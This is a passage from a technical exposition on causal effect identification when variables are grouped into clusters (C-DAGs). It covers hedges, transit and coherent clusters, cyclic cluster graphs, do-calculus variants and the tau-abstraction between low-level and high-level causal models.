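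Anand and colleagues also checked this in simulations. They took a C-DAG that permits back-door adjustment for a cluster Z, gave Z ten variables and generated 100 random compatible diagrams. For each diagram they simulated 100 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5,000 to 100,000 observations. They then estimated the effect twice, once with the formula from the C-DAG and once with the formula from the diagram. The average difference between the two estimates was negligible, and its standard error shrank as the data sets grew.

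### What it means when the algorithm fails

Completeness means that if the ID algorithm fails on a C-DAG, there is a compatible diagram in which the effect is not identifiable. The proof uses hedges, the structures that make effects unidentifiable. A hedge consists of two nested groups of nodes. Two-headed edges connect the nodes within each group, and the arrows in both groups lead to the same final nodes, which are outcomes or affect them. Only the larger group contains any treatment variables. In the simplest case, X → Y with a two-headed edge between X and Y, the groups are {Y} and {X, Y}.

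An effect is identifiable from observational data exactly when the graph contains no hedge for it. Anand and colleagues show that if a C-DAG contains a hedge for an effect, some compatible diagram does too. To construct one, they replace each edge between two clusters with edges of the same type between every member of one and every member of the other. Inside each cluster, they arrange the variables in a chain, with both an arrow and a two-headed edge between neighbours. Grouping the variables by cluster then gives back the original C-DAG.

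When the identification algorithm fails on a C-DAG, the effect may still be identifiable from the true diagram. *Invariance of Clustering Operations in Causal Effect Identification* notes that completeness results for C-DAGs establish non-identifiability only for some diagram that yields the clustered graph, and the true diagram may have far fewer edges than that one. A researcher may therefore still succeed by learning more about the clusters or by dividing them differently. If the algorithm fails on the true diagram, however, no method can compute the effect from that diagram and the observational data alone.

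A second simulation by Anand and colleagues suggests how often this could happen. They chose a C-DAG from which the effect is not identifiable and generated 100 compatible diagrams at random, again with ten variables in Z. Over 100 repetitions, the effect was unidentifiable in 86% of the diagrams on average. In the remaining 14%, the effect was identifiable from the full diagram but not from the C-DAG. These percentages apply to one C-DAG and one way of generating random diagrams, and they could be very different for the diagrams that occur in practice.

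### L3: counterfactuals about clusters

Theorem 7 covers the richest causal layer. Suppose an SCM M has a causal diagram G, and G_C is a C-DAG compatible with G. Then there is an SCM M_C whose variables are the clusters, whose causal diagram is exactly G_C, and which assigns the same probability to every counterfactual statement about clusters:

P_M(y_x, …, z_w) = P_{M_C}(y_x, …, z_w)

Anand and colleagues prove this by constructing M_C. Each cluster becomes a single variable whose value is the list of its members' values. The background variables and their distribution stay the same. Only the functions need to be rewritten, because a member of a cluster may depend on other members, but a cluster's function cannot take the cluster itself as an argument. They therefore substitute the members' functions into one another until only other clusters and background variables remain as arguments.

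For example, let a fine model contain these functions, with Z = {Z1, Z2}:

- Z1 = X + U1
- Z2 = 2·Z1 + U2
- Y = Z2 + U3

Substituting the first function into the second gives Z2 = 2X + 2U1 + U2. The function for the cluster is then Z = (X + U1, 2X + 2U1 + U2), whose right-hand side no longer contains Z1 or Z2. If we set X to 3, both models give Z1 = 3 + U1 and Z2 = 6 + 2U1 + U2, and if we set Z to (0, 5), both give Y = 5 + U3.

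The two models thus agree at each background state u under every intervention on whole clusters, so they agree on every probability about whole clusters at all three causal layers.

The theorem also allows researchers to use algorithms for identifying counterfactuals on C-DAGs. Anand and colleagues give an example that uses CTFID, an algorithm by Correa, Lee and Bareinboim. X is a drug, Y is recovery, and Z is a cluster of factors that may affect both. A patient who took the drug wants to know how likely he would have been to recover without it. The quantity is P(Y_{X=0} = 1 | X = 1), which belongs to L3 because it combines the treatment the patient actually received with the outcome under a different one. The algorithm returns

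P(Y_{X=0} = 1 | X = 1) = Σ_z P(Y = 1 | X = 0, z) P(z | X = 1)

The formula follows in three steps. First, the weights P(z | X = 1) are the proportions of treated patients with each value z of Z. Second, among patients with the same z, whether someone took the drug is independent of how they would do without it, because Z accounts for all the confounding. Untreated patients can therefore stand in for treated patients with the same z. Third, the untreated patients' outcomes without the drug are the ones that actually occurred, so the probability of Y = 1 without the drug is P(Y = 1 | X = 0, z).

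The counterfactual formula differs from back-door adjustment only in its weights. Back-door adjustment weights by P(z), the distribution of Z in the whole population, and so predicts what would happen if nobody took the drug. The counterfactual formula weights by the distribution of Z among the people who took the drug.

The same formula applies to the drug model from the first section, where Z is hypertension and Y is survival. About 73.7% of treated patients have hypertension. Without the drug, 70% of patients with hypertension survive, compared with about 30.7% of the others. The formula gives 0.70 × 0.737 + 0.307 × 0.263 ≈ 0.60, so about 60% of the treated patients would have survived without the drug, compared with 40% of the whole population. If Z were a cluster of many patient characteristics, the sum would run over their joint values, and the formula would hold regardless of how those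 characteristics affected one another.

Even with Theorem 7, some counterfactuals are not identifiable, because the C-DAG and data may not be enough to determine which SCM over the clusters is the matching one.

### What grouping loses

Grouping variables without merging their values therefore preserves all probabilities about whole clusters at every causal layer. It also preserves some probabilities about single members, because a cluster's value lists the value of each member. For example, M_C determines the distribution of blood pressure after an intervention on another cluster.

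M_C cannot represent an intervention on part of a cluster. In the fine model above, setting Z1 to 0 changes Z2 to U2. Consider a second fine model in which Z2 is computed directly as 2X + 2U1 + U2, so that Z1 and Z2 have a common cause but neither affects the other. In this model, setting Z1 to 0 does not change Z2. Both fine models give the same function for Z and the same SCM over the clusters, even though Z1 affects Z2 only in the first.

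The two models also differ in the edges between clusters, since X affects Z2 only through Z1 in the first model and directly in the second. Their shared C-DAG, X → Z → Y, does not show this difference. Such details do not change any probability in M_C, but they can determine whether a researcher who does not know M_C can compute an effect from data.

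## When grouping variables makes an effect unidentifiable

Any formula that the ID algorithm derives from a C-DAG is correct, but the algorithm may find no formula for an effect that is identifiable from the full causal diagram. Whether this happens depends on which variables share a cluster, and grouping the variables differently often avoids it.

### How a grouping loses an effect

In the lisinopril example of Anand and colleagues, front-door adjustment through sleep quality S still works when all four pre-treatment variables share a cluster.

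The grouping with W = {S, B} and Z = {A, C} allows neither front-door nor back-door adjustment. Front-door adjustment needs a node that carries the drug's effect and has no unobserved common cause with the drug. S meets this requirement, but W does not because it also contains blood pressure, whose two-headed edges link W to X. Back-door adjustment fails because conditioning on W would mean conditioning on sleep quality, an effect of the drug.

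Another of their examples has two treatments, two outcomes and two covariates. With the full diagram, a researcher can adjust for both covariates:

P(y₁, y₂ | do(x₁, x₂)) = Σ_{z₁,z₂} P(y₁, y₂ | x₁, x₂, z₁, z₂) P(z₁, z₂)

Grouping each pair gives a C-DAG with the nodes X, Y and Z, in which the effect of X on Y is no longer identifiable. Two-headed edges now connect Z to both X and Y. Conditioning on Z opens the path X ↔ Z ↔ Y, because Z is a collider on that path, but not conditioning on Z leaves the confounding by Z itself uncorrected.

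Keeping the covariates separate solves the problem. The unobserved cause shared with the treatments acts on Z1, and the one shared with the outcomes acts on Z2, so conditioning on both covariates opens no path between X and Y:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_{z₁,z₂} P(y | x, z₁, z₂) P(z₁, z₂)

Keeping the treatments separate also works, even with the covariates grouped:

P(y | do(x₁, x₂)) = Σ_{z,x₁′} P(y | x₁′, x₂, z) P(x₁′, z)

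The value x₁ does not appear on the right-hand side, so setting X1 makes no difference to the outcomes once X2 is set. Only X1 shares an unobserved cause with the covariates, and only X2 affects the outcomes directly. A single node for both treatments has both properties, which together block identification.

The internal structure of a treatment or outcome cluster can matter as well. Anand and colleagues give three diagrams with treatments X1 and X2 and outcomes Y1 and Y2. Grouping the treatments and the outcomes turns all three into the same C-DAG, X → Y with a two-headed edge between X and Y, from which the effect is never identifiable. In one of the three diagrams, however, it is:

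P(y₁, y₂ | do(x₁, x₂)) = P(y₁ | x₁, x₂) Σ_{x₁′} P(y₂ | x₁′, x₂, y₁) P(x₁′)

The first factor needs no correction for confounding. The sum corrects for an unobserved common cause of X1 and Y2. This works only because neither X1 and X2 nor Y1 and Y2 share an unobserved common cause. The other two diagrams contain such confounding, and the C-DAG cannot show whether it is present.

In the simulation by Anand and colleagues described in the previous section, the grouping alone was to blame in about one in seven diagrams.

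All these losses involve unobserved common causes, which the diagram shows as two-headed edges. A hedge, the structure that makes an effect unidentifiable, needs these edges. If the full diagram has no two-headed edges, an acyclic grouping cannot make the effect of one cluster on another unidentifiable.

### What carries over to the full diagram

Tabell, Tikka and Karvanen (2025), in *Clustering and Pruning in Causal Data Fusion*, call an operation on a graph identification invariant for an effect if the effect is identifiable after the operation exactly when it was identifiable before. For a grouping, this combines two claims:

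- If the effect is identifiable from the grouped graph, it is identifiable from the original.
- If the effect is unidentifiable from the grouped graph, it is unidentifiable from the original.

The first claim holds under the mild conditions that the grouping creates no cycle and the cluster contains only observed variables. Nykänen, Tabell and colleagues derive it from the do-calculus results for C-DAGs in *Invariance of Clustering Operations in Causal Effect Identification*. When the conditions hold, a researcher can take the formula from the grouped graph and replace the cluster's value with the list of its members' values.

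Suppose Z and U are both common causes of a treatment and an outcome, and nobody has measured U. The effect is not identifiable, but if a researcher groups Z with U and treats the cluster as observed, back-door adjustment for the cluster appears to identify it. Tabell and colleagues use a similar example to show why the data must include every cluster member that directly affects variables outside the cluster.

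The second claim can fail even when a grouping creates no cycle. Suppose X affects T1, X and T1 share an unobserved cause, T2 affects Y, and the diagram has no other edges. X has no effect on Y, so P(y | do(x)) = P(y). Grouping T1 with T2 creates the path X → T → Y and leaves a two-headed edge between X and T, so the effect becomes unidentifiable. Nykänen and colleagues give a similar counterexample, in which a grouping creates a directed path from treatment to outcome that the original graph lacks.

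### Transit clusters

In *Clustering and Structural Robustness in Causal Diagrams*, Tikka, Helske and Karvanen describe a type of cluster for which both claims hold under certain conditions. They start from the idea that effects flow through a cluster, so its internal structure often does not matter. They call a member a receiver if it has a parent outside the cluster, and an emitter if it has a child outside. A member can be both. Unobserved common causes count as parents here.

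A set of variables is a transit cluster if it satisfies five conditions:

1. All receivers have the same parents outside the cluster.
2. All emitters have the same children outside the cluster.
3. Every member remains connected to a receiver or an emitter after one deletes all arrows into receivers and out of emitters.
4. If the cluster has emitters, every receiver is an emitter or has a directed path to one.
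5. If the cluster has receivers, every emitter is a receiver or has a directed path from one.

For example, suppose a treatment affects R1 and R2, R1 affects E1, R2 affects E2, and both E1 and E2 affect the outcome. The four intermediate variables form a transit cluster. The four variables would still form one if the treatment also affected the outcome through another variable outside the cluster. But if a variable outside the cluster affected R1 and not R2, condition 1 would fail.

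Grouping a transit cluster never creates a cycle, but it can still make an effect unidentifiable. Consider the chain R → E → X → Y, with two-headed edges between R and X and between R and Y. R and E form a transit cluster. The effect of X on Y is identifiable, and any value e of E gives the same answer:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_r P(x, y | r, e) P(r) / Σ_r P(x | r, e) P(r)

The formula adjusts for R to predict, from the data, the joint distribution of X and Y in an experiment that sets E to e. In that experiment no open path would confound X and Y, so the conditional probability of Y given X would equal the effect of X on Y. But this calculation averages over R and fixes E, which a researcher cannot do after grouping them into a single node. The grouped graph contains a hedge, a structure that makes the effect unidentifiable from that graph.

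Tikka, Helske and Karvanen prove that an effect is identifiable after grouping a transit cluster exactly when it was identifiable before, provided that the cluster is plain or congested, contains no treatment or outcome variable, and has only observed emitters. A plain cluster has no unobserved common cause with any variable outside it. A congested cluster lies entirely within one c-component, a set of variables connected by two-headed edges. The cluster {R, E} is not plain, because R has two-headed edges to variables outside it. It is also not congested, because E has no two-headed edges and so is not in R's c-component.

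### Finding transit clusters

Testing every subset of variables would take too long in a large graph. Tikka, Helske and Karvanen avoid this by first searching for transit components, which are transit clusters whose members are all connected inside the cluster. Receivers share their outside parents, so they must all be children of the same node, and emitters must likewise all be parents of the same node. The algorithm therefore goes through pairs of nodes, taking the children of one as candidate receivers and the parents of the other as candidate emitters.

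For each pair, the algorithm keeps only the candidate receivers that lead to a candidate emitter, and the candidate emitters that a candidate receiver leads to. It then deletes the arrows into the receivers and out of the emitters, collects everything still connected to them, and checks each connected piece against the first two conditions. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the graph. A graph with n variables has at most n(n + 1)/2 − 1 transit components.

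A second algorithm combines the components. The union of two disjoint transit clusters with the same outside parents and the same outside children is also a transit cluster, and repeated unions of this kind produce all the others. The number of transit clusters can grow exponentially, but the algorithm takes only polynomial time to find each one, and a researcher can stop it as soon as it finds a useful cluster.

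This was applied to a published model of Sangiovese grapes to study how vineyard treatments affect grape weight. For illustration, an unobserved common cause of the treatment and the weight was added, which gave a graph with 16 nodes and 57 edges. The search grouped all 13 intermediate variables, which describe the soil, the plants and the must, into one transit cluster. The ID algorithm's formula for the original graph multiplies 13 conditional probabilities for these variables, while the formula for the grouped graph is ordinary front-door adjustment. Clustering and identification together took half a second, whereas software that tried to simplify the long formula directly ran for 132 seconds without success.

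### Conditions that cover more clusters

Transit clusters are restrictive because all receivers must have the same outside parents, and all emitters the same outside children. Nykänen and colleagues replace these requirements with coherence. A cluster is coherent if a directed path runs from each of its outside parents to each of its outside children through members of the cluster only. Every transit cluster is coherent, and grouping the variables in a coherent cluster creates no cycles or new directed connections between outside variables.

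Their main theorem applies to any grouping that creates no cycle and any effect whose treatments and outcomes lie outside the cluster. Such a grouping is identification invariant for the effect if and only if a hedge for the effect in the grouped graph implies a hedge for it in the original graph. An effect that is identifiable in the grouped graph is always identifiable in the original, so a grouping fails to be invariant only when it creates a hedge for an effect that had none.

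Checking this for every effect would be laborious, so Nykänen and colleagues give three conditions on a coherent cluster. Any one of them guarantees invariance for all effects between variables outside the cluster:

- **Plain:** no two-headed edge connects a member to a variable outside.
- **c-coherent:** one member has all of the cluster's outside parents, including the unobserved ones. From this member, a directed path inside the cluster leads to each outside child, and two-headed edges connect all the members on that path. The path may consist of the single member alone.
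- **c-isolated:** one member has all of the cluster's outside parents, and no chain of two-headed edges connects the cluster to any outside variable that it affects.

The cluster {R, E} is coherent but meets none of these conditions. It is not c-coherent because no two-headed edge connects R and E, and it is not c-isolated because R has a two-headed edge to X, which the cluster affects.

The conditions also allow repeated grouping. Nykänen and colleagues took a model of sleep medication use, added two-headed edges for illustration, and reduced seven variables to one node in three steps, each of which satisfied one of the conditions. The smaller graph shows that, in the original, the effect of population density on medication use is identifiable, but the effects of interventions that include demography or socioeconomic status are not.

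None of the three conditions is necessary, and finding a complete structural criterion remains an open problem. When a cluster satisfies none of them, a researcher can sometimes still show that an effect is unidentifiable by deleting edges from the original graph until the cluster satisfies one, then grouping it. If the effect is unidentifiable from the resulting graph, it is also unidentifiable from the original, because restoring the deleted edges cannot make it identifiable.

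### Choosing groupings automatically

Some methods search for a good grouping instead of testing a given one. In *Causal DAG Summarization (Full Version)*, Zeng, Markakis and colleagues (2025) start with a full causal graph that is too large for an expert to check. They seek an acyclic grouping that has no more than a set number of nodes and preserves as many of the graph's conditional independencies as possible. Finding the best such grouping is NP-hard.

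Zeng and colleagues' greedy algorithm, CaGreS, repeatedly merges the pair of nodes whose merger would add the fewest edges. They measure loss this way because they prove that grouping variables has the same effect on the independencies as adding edges to the original graph. The added edges include those between previously unconnected members of the new cluster, and those that give every member the same outside parents and children. The algorithm skips a pair if a directed path of two or more arrows connects them, since merging them would create a cycle. Users can also forbid clusters of variables with unrelated meanings.

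In the graph with arrows A → B, A → C, B → D, C → D and D → E, B and C have the same parent and the same child, so merging them adds only an edge between B and C, which loses their independence given A. Merging B and D adds three edges, A → D, C → B and B → E, and preserves fewer independences. CaGreS would therefore merge B and C rather than B and D.

This criterion applies to the graph as a whole and does not ensure that any particular effect remains identifiable. Zeng and colleagues work mainly with graphs that have no two-headed edges, where an acyclic grouping cannot create a hedge. In a graph with unobserved common causes, a merger that adds few edges may still create one, as grouping R with E does. Researchers who use such a method should therefore check whether the effects of interest are still identifiable in the grouped graph.

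### Testing a proposed grouping

These results suggest the following procedure for a single observational data set:

1. **List the effects of interest.** Keep their treatments and outcomes as separate nodes where possible, because the invariance conditions do not cover clusters that contain them.
2. **Remove irrelevant variables.** For each effect, delete the variables that do not affect the outcome, directly or indirectly. Tabell and colleagues show that this does not change whether the effect is identifiable. It also prevents a cluster from inheriting two-headed edges from a variable that plays no part in the problem.
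3. **Draw the grouped graph.** Check that it has no cycles and that every cluster consists of observed variables.
4. **Run the ID algorithm on the grouped graph.** If it returns a formula, the grouping is good enough for that effect, and the formula is valid for the original variables.
5. **If it fails, run the algorithm on the full diagram, if one is available.** Success there means that the grouping caused the failure. If the algorithm fails there too, no regrouping will help, and the researcher needs other data or stronger assumptions.
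6. **Without a full diagram, check the invariance conditions.** Experts may know enough about a cluster to say that it is plain, c-coherent or c-isolated, even if they cannot draw all of its internal arrows. If every cluster satisfies one of these conditions, the effect is unidentifiable whatever the remaining details are.
7. **Otherwise, split a cluster and return to step 3.** Good candidates are clusters that mix effects of the treatment with variables that precede it, as {S, B} does, and clusters whose two-headed edges to the treatment and to the outcome belong to different members, as with Z1 and Z2. A split helps only if the researcher knows which edges belong to which part.

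## Groupings that create cycles

Many natural groupings are inadmissible because they create a cycle among the clusters. Yvernes and colleagues mention sectors of an economy and regions of the brain, where researchers may know how the groups affect one another but not which firms or neurons are involved. Groups of artificial neurons that span several network layers can also create cycles. Work published in 2025 shows how to draw causal conclusions from such groupings.

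### What the cycle means

Suppose a affects b, b affects c, and a researcher groups a with c. For example, a and c could be a patient's blood pressure before and after a treatment b. The arrow a → b becomes {a, c} → {b}, and b → c becomes {b} → {a, c}, so the two clusters form a cycle even though the original diagram has none. The cycle appears only because b comes between a and c. There is no feedback, since no variable affects itself.

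The C-DAG does not show whether a or c comes first, so it is compatible with both a → b → c and c → b → a. Suppose that in the first diagram a is a fair coin flip, b equals a with probability 0.9, and c equals b with probability 0.9. The reversed chain can produce the same joint distribution. But setting b to 1 gives c = 1 with probability 0.9 in the first diagram and 0.5 in the second, so the effect of b on {a, c} is not identifiable from the C-DAG. If the researcher also knew that a comes before c, only the first diagram would remain, and the effect would be P(a) P(c | b).

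Neither diagram contains an unobserved common cause, so a cyclic grouping, unlike an acyclic one, can make an effect unidentifiable without any.

### Why ordinary d-separation is not enough

The theorems of Anand and colleagues assume an acyclic C-DAG. Ferreira and Assaad (2025), in *Identifying Macro Causal Effects in a C-DMG over ADMGs*, proved that one direction of these theorems still holds when the cluster graph has cycles. If the underlying diagram is acyclic, any d-separation in the cluster graph holds in every compatible diagram, and any equation derived with do-calculus is correct. The converse can fail when the researcher knows how many variables each cluster contains.

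In their counterexample, X and Y are single variables, W contains two variables, and the clusters form the cycle X → Y → W → X. Rule 2 of do-calculus allows replacing do(x) with an observation of x only if X and Y are d-separated after the arrows out of X are removed. The path X ← W ← Y remains open in the cluster graph, so the rule does not apply there. But no compatible diagram contains such a path, because a member of W that was both an effect of Y and a cause of X would create a cycle. The only compatible diagrams are W1 → X → Y → W2 and W2 → X → Y → W1, and P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x) in both.

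Removing edges from the cluster graph causes a further problem, which Yvernes and colleagues illustrate with a cluster of two variables and a cluster of one, as in the a, b, c example. Removing the arrows out of b leaves {a, c} → {b}. This graph is compatible with three patterns of arrows: a → b alone, c → b alone, or both. No diagram compatible with the original cluster graph can produce the third pattern, because one of a and c must be an effect of b and so cannot also be its cause. A rule might fail in this third pattern even though it holds in every diagram that can arise.

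### A separation test for cyclic C-DAGs

Yvernes (2025), in *Note on the identification of total effect in Cluster-DAGs with cycles*, keeps the usual idea of compatibility but allows cycles in the cluster graph. The diagram over the variables must still be acyclic, and the rules for edges between clusters stay the same. The note adds that a cluster has an arrow or a two-headed edge to itself exactly when two of its members have an edge of that type between them.

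A compatible diagram exists if and only if the C-DAG has no cycle consisting only of single-variable clusters. In any other cycle, some cluster has at least two variables, so one can receive the incoming arrows and another can send the outgoing ones.

Two sets of clusters X and Y are separated given Z if they are d-separated in every compatible diagram. Showing that they are not separated requires finding one compatible diagram with an open path between them. If the path has colliders, the diagram also needs a directed path from each collider to a variable in Z, unless the collider is itself in Z. But the path between X and Y and the directed paths from its colliders may each be possible separately and still form a cycle together.

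Yvernes therefore searches for the path and its additional branches as one object, a "structure of interest". In such a structure, every node has at most one outgoing arrow, or has two outgoing arrows and no incoming edges. The structure connects X and Y given Z if it meets three conditions:

1. It contains members of both X and Y.
2. Every node without a child in the structure belongs to X, Y or Z.
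3. No node with a child in the structure belongs to Z.

An acyclic diagram contains a connecting structure exactly when X and Y are not d-separated given Z. The test for a C-DAG relies on this fact and does not require listing all the compatible diagrams.

### The two-step method

The note's method, which Yvernes and colleagues later developed further, uses two graphs over the individual variables. In both graphs, the members of each cluster are numbered in causal order, so that no later member affects an earlier one.

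In the **canonical compatible graph**, each arrow V → W between clusters becomes a single arrow from the first member of V to the last member of W. If a cluster has an arrow to itself, each of its members has an arrow to every later member. Each two-headed edge in the C-DAG becomes all the two-headed edges it could stand for. Adding this graph to any compatible diagram whose members are numbered in the same order gives another compatible diagram.

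The **unfolded graph** is the canonical graph plus every arrow that the C-DAG permits and that would not create a cycle if added alone. It contains every compatible diagram, up to a renumbering of the members. It may also contain cycles, because arrows that create no cycle individually may create one together.

The two steps are then:

1. Search the unfolded graph for a structure that connects X and Y given Z.
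2. Add the structure to the canonical graph. If the result has a cycle, discard the structure and continue searching. If not, the result is a compatible diagram in which X and Y are connected.

If no structure passes the second step, X and Y are separated. In the a, b, c example, both graphs are the chain a → b → c, where a and c stand for whichever members come first and last.

For an intervention, one removes edges from the unfolded graph before the search but leaves the canonical graph intact for the second step. The removed edges therefore still rule out impossible diagrams, which solves the problem caused by removing edges from the C-DAG.

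Large clusters would make the unfolded graph too big to search. Yvernes proved in the note that reducing every cluster of more than four variables to four doesn't change whether two sets of clusters are separated. An open path needs at most one member of a cluster as a fork, one as a collider and one as an intermediate step, and a fourth member can take any remaining arrows. Yvernes and colleagues lowered the number to three and gave an example in which reducing clusters to two variables loses a connection.

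### The calculus for arbitrary groupings

The note's theorem only covers removing edges at whole clusters, so it does not fully cover Rule 3 of do-calculus, which keeps the edges into those members of the treatment cluster X that affect the variables being conditioned on. In a cyclic C-DAG, which members affect those variables depends on the underlying causal diagram. The note nevertheless treats its separation test as a complete account of do-calculus, because each rule requires a d-separation after removing certain edges.

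Yvernes and colleagues therefore changed the test for Rule 3. They keep the edges into X and count only structures in which every childless node is an outcome, a conditioning variable or a variable held fixed by another intervention. Rules 1 and 2 are close to Pearl's originals.

They proved that all three rules are sound for any grouping that has a compatible diagram. The rules are also "atomically complete", meaning that when one does not apply, Pearl's corresponding rule fails in at least one compatible diagram. For an acyclic C-DAG, the unfolded graph is itself a compatible diagram, and the calculus gives the same results as Anand and colleagues' calculus.

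Atomic completeness concerns one rule at a time. Two compatible diagrams might require different sequences of rules to reach the same formula, and the calculus could then fail to derive a formula for an identifiable effect. Yvernes and colleagues leave open whether this can happen. Their results cover observational and interventional quantities but not counterfactual ones.

The calculus also depends on the number of variables in each cluster. Overestimating this number is safe but may lose some valid conclusions. Underestimating it can produce false conclusions, because the method then leaves out some compatible diagrams. If the number is unknown, it is always safe to assume three.

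### A worked example

This example is modelled on one by Yvernes and colleagues. X is the dose of a drug, A is its level in the blood, and Y is recovery. B is a cluster of three kidney tests taken at different times. Doctors use some of the tests to choose the dose, and the drug affects some of the test results. The only edges in the C-DAG are X → A, A → Y, A → B and B → X, so it contains the cycle X → A → B → X.

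The canonical graph has the arrows B1 → X, X → A, A → B3 and A → Y. The unfolded graph adds A → B2 and B2 → X, since neither creates a cycle on its own. It omits B3 → X and A → B1 because the canonical graph already has paths from X to B3 and from B1 to A.

To test whether P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x), Rule 2 removes the arrow out of X from the unfolded graph. Only one structure then connects X and Y:

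X ← B2 ← A → Y

The canonical graph contains X → A, so adding this structure creates the cycle X → A → B2 → X. The second step discards the structure, and Rule 2 applies. The effect is identifiable, and P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x).

Confounding would require a single kidney test that both responds to the drug level and influences the dose that produced that level, which no test can do. Ordinary d-separation on the C-DAG cannot rule this out because it treats the three tests as one node.

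### Cycles from grouping and cycles from feedback

Ferreira and Assaad study the effects of whole clusters on other whole clusters, which they call macro effects. They began, in *Identifying Macro Conditional Independencies and Macro Total Effects in Summary Causal Graphs* (2024), with graphs in which each cluster is a time series. Such graphs easily contain cycles. If yesterday's sales affect today's prices and yesterday's prices affect today's sales, the graph has arrows in both directions between the two series, even though each effect runs forward in time.

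Their later paper on acyclic diagrams extends the results to arbitrary clusters. It uses ordinary d-separation, and do-calculus is complete for each rule if the cluster sizes are unknown or if no single-variable cluster lies on a cycle. The sizes may be unknown early in the design of a study, for example when an epidemiologist plans to measure the effect of salary on stress but hasn't decided which variables will represent each. When the sizes are known and a single-variable cluster lies on a cycle, the method of Yvernes and colleagues can identify effects that cannot be identified with ordinary d-separation, as with the kidney tests.

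Real systems can also have feedback between individual variables. In *Identifying Macro Causal Effects in C-DMGs over DMGs*, Ferreira and Assaad (2025) give the example of poor mental health and substance use, which can reinforce each other within hours. For such systems, they replace d-separation with σ-separation, a stricter test that Forré and Mooij developed for graphs with feedback. Under σ-separation, conditioning on a non-collider closes a path only if an arrow on the path points from that node to a node outside its cycle.

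The d-separation and σ-separation tests can disagree about the same graph. In X → Z ⇄ W ← Y, where Z and W affect each other, conditioning on Z and W d-separates X from Y. If the cycle comes only from grouping, X and Y are indeed independent given Z and W. If Z and W are in a real feedback loop, X and Y may still be dependent, and σ-separation does not separate them. A researcher must therefore know whether feedback is possible before choosing a test.

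With σ-separation, each rule of do-calculus is sound and complete on cluster graphs with clusters of any size. But even when the full feedback graph is known, nobody has proved that this version of do-calculus finds every identifiable effect.

### Which effects are lost

Ferreira and Assaad give a simple way to detect many unidentifiable effects in a cyclic cluster graph over acyclic diagrams. One adds a two-headed edge between every two clusters that lie on the same cycle, then looks for a hedge. A cycle therefore has much the same consequences as an unobserved common cause. The criterion is valid under the same conditions on cluster sizes as their completeness result.

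Under those conditions, an effect is never identifiable if the treatment and the outcome lie on a common cycle. In some compatible diagram, part of the outcome affects part of the treatment. This creates a non-causal path that must be blocked, but every variable on it is an effect of the outcome, so adjusting for any of them would introduce bias.

A cycle can also block identification when it contains only the treatment and an intermediate cluster. In the kidney example, the criterion adds a two-headed edge between X and A, which creates a hedge. If the researcher did not know the cluster sizes, the effect would be unidentifiable, because X might contain two doses, and the first might affect a kidney test that influences the second. Knowing that X is a single dose rules this out.

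Cycles that do not include the treatment can be harmless. In another of Ferreira and Assaad's examples, the outcome Y lies on a cycle with two other clusters and shares an unobserved cause with W. The joint effect of X and Z on Y is still identifiable:

P(y | do(x, z)) = Σ_w P(y | x, z, w) P(w | z)

If the criterion finds no hedge, however, the effect is not guaranteed to be identifiable. Ferreira and Assaad know of no counterexample, but they have not proved that none exists.

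Researchers who have the full diagram can avoid these losses by choosing a grouping without cycles. Tabell, Nykänen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Practical Clustering of Variables in Causal Graphs*, give an algorithm that finds all clusters of a type they call conduits, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the graph. To form a candidate, it starts from one variable, repeatedly adds other children of the same parents, and takes all descendants of the result. It then starts from another variable, repeatedly adds other parents of the same children, and takes all ancestors. The variables in both sets form the candidate cluster. (Some candidates use only one of the two sets.)

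A candidate is a conduit if it is also coherent. This rules out {a, c} in the chain a → b → c, because b is both a parent and a child of the cluster, so the directed path that coherence requires would have to run from b back to itself.

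## Matching a fine model one causal layer at a time

The clusters in the preceding sections record the value of every member. A coarse model can also merge values, as a calorie count does, so that one coarse value stands for many fine ones. It is then less clear what agreement between the two models means. Xia and Bareinboim define agreement separately for each causal quantity. They call the fine model low-level and the coarse model high-level.

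### The abstraction function

The high-level variables are constructed by grouping low-level variables into clusters and then merging the joint values of each cluster. The grouping must be admissible, but it can leave out some low-level variables, which the high-level model then omits. The abstraction function τ combines these two steps. It consists of one function per cluster, so the value of a high-level variable depends only on the low-level variables in its cluster.

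In the nutrition example, the low-level variables are the restaurant R, the dish D, the grams of carbohydrate C, fat F and protein P in the dish, and the customer's body mass index B. A food scientist believes that only calories matter for body mass. She omits R, leaves D and B as they are, and turns C, F and P into a calorie count Z:

τ(R, D, C, F, P, B) = (D, 4C + 9F + 4P, B)

The three nutrients make up the calorie count Z rather than cause it, so no one can change Z without changing at least one of them.

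### Which queries have a high-level counterpart

Some low-level probabilities have no translation. P(C = 5) has none because C is only part of a cluster. P(C = 5, F = 0, P = 0) covers the whole cluster but has none either, because other meals also contain 20 calories. If all amounts are whole grams, six meals contain 20 calories, each with no fat and a total of five grams of carbohydrate and protein. The high-level model contains only their combined probability, P(Z = 20).

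An event is therefore translatable if it concerns whole clusters and, for each low-level value it includes, also includes every value that tau merges with it. An intervention must also set whole clusters, but it can set them to a single low-level value. Setting (C, F, P) to either (5, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 5) translates to setting Z to 20. If these two meals affect body mass differently, no high-level model can match both interventions. The abstract invariance condition, which the next section explains, rules out such cases.

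Another example from Xia and Bareinboim shows the problem with intervening on only part of a cluster. A law needs the approval of two branches of government, and the high-level variable records only whether both vote yes. Making one branch vote yes does not determine this variable, since the other branch may still vote no. Even when interventions are restricted to whole clusters, every intervention in the high-level model is the translation of at least one low-level intervention.

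### Q-tau consistency

Let Q be a translatable low-level query. A high-level model is Q-tau consistent with the low-level model if

Σ P_L(Y_x = y, …, W_z = w) = P_H(Y′_{τ(x)} = y′, …, W′_{τ(z)} = w′)

P_L and P_H are probabilities in the low-level and high-level models, and Y′ and W′ are the high-level variables for the clusters Y and W. The sum runs over all low-level values y, …, w that τ maps to y′, …, w′. The left side is Q, and the right side is its translation, τ(Q).

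The equation covers all three causal layers. For calories at L1, it requires P_H(Z = 20) to equal the total probability of the six meals.

A high-level model is Li-tau consistent if the equation holds for every translatable query in causal layer i. Because each causal layer contains the ones below it, L3-tau consistency implies L2-tau consistency, which implies L1-tau consistency. Any quantity computable from matching queries also matches, including conditional probabilities, which are ratios of two joint probabilities.

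### A drug given in two doses

Xia and Bareinboim show how a model can match one causal layer and fail at the next with a study of a cancer drug. Patients take the second dose a month after the first. The low-level model has four yes-or-no variables: whether a patient is wealthy (R), takes the first dose (A), takes the second dose (B) and recovers (Y). Its functions are:

- R = U_RY
- A = R ⊕ U_A
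- B = (R ∧ A) ⊕ U_B
- Y = (A ∧ B ∧ U_RY) ⊕ U_Y

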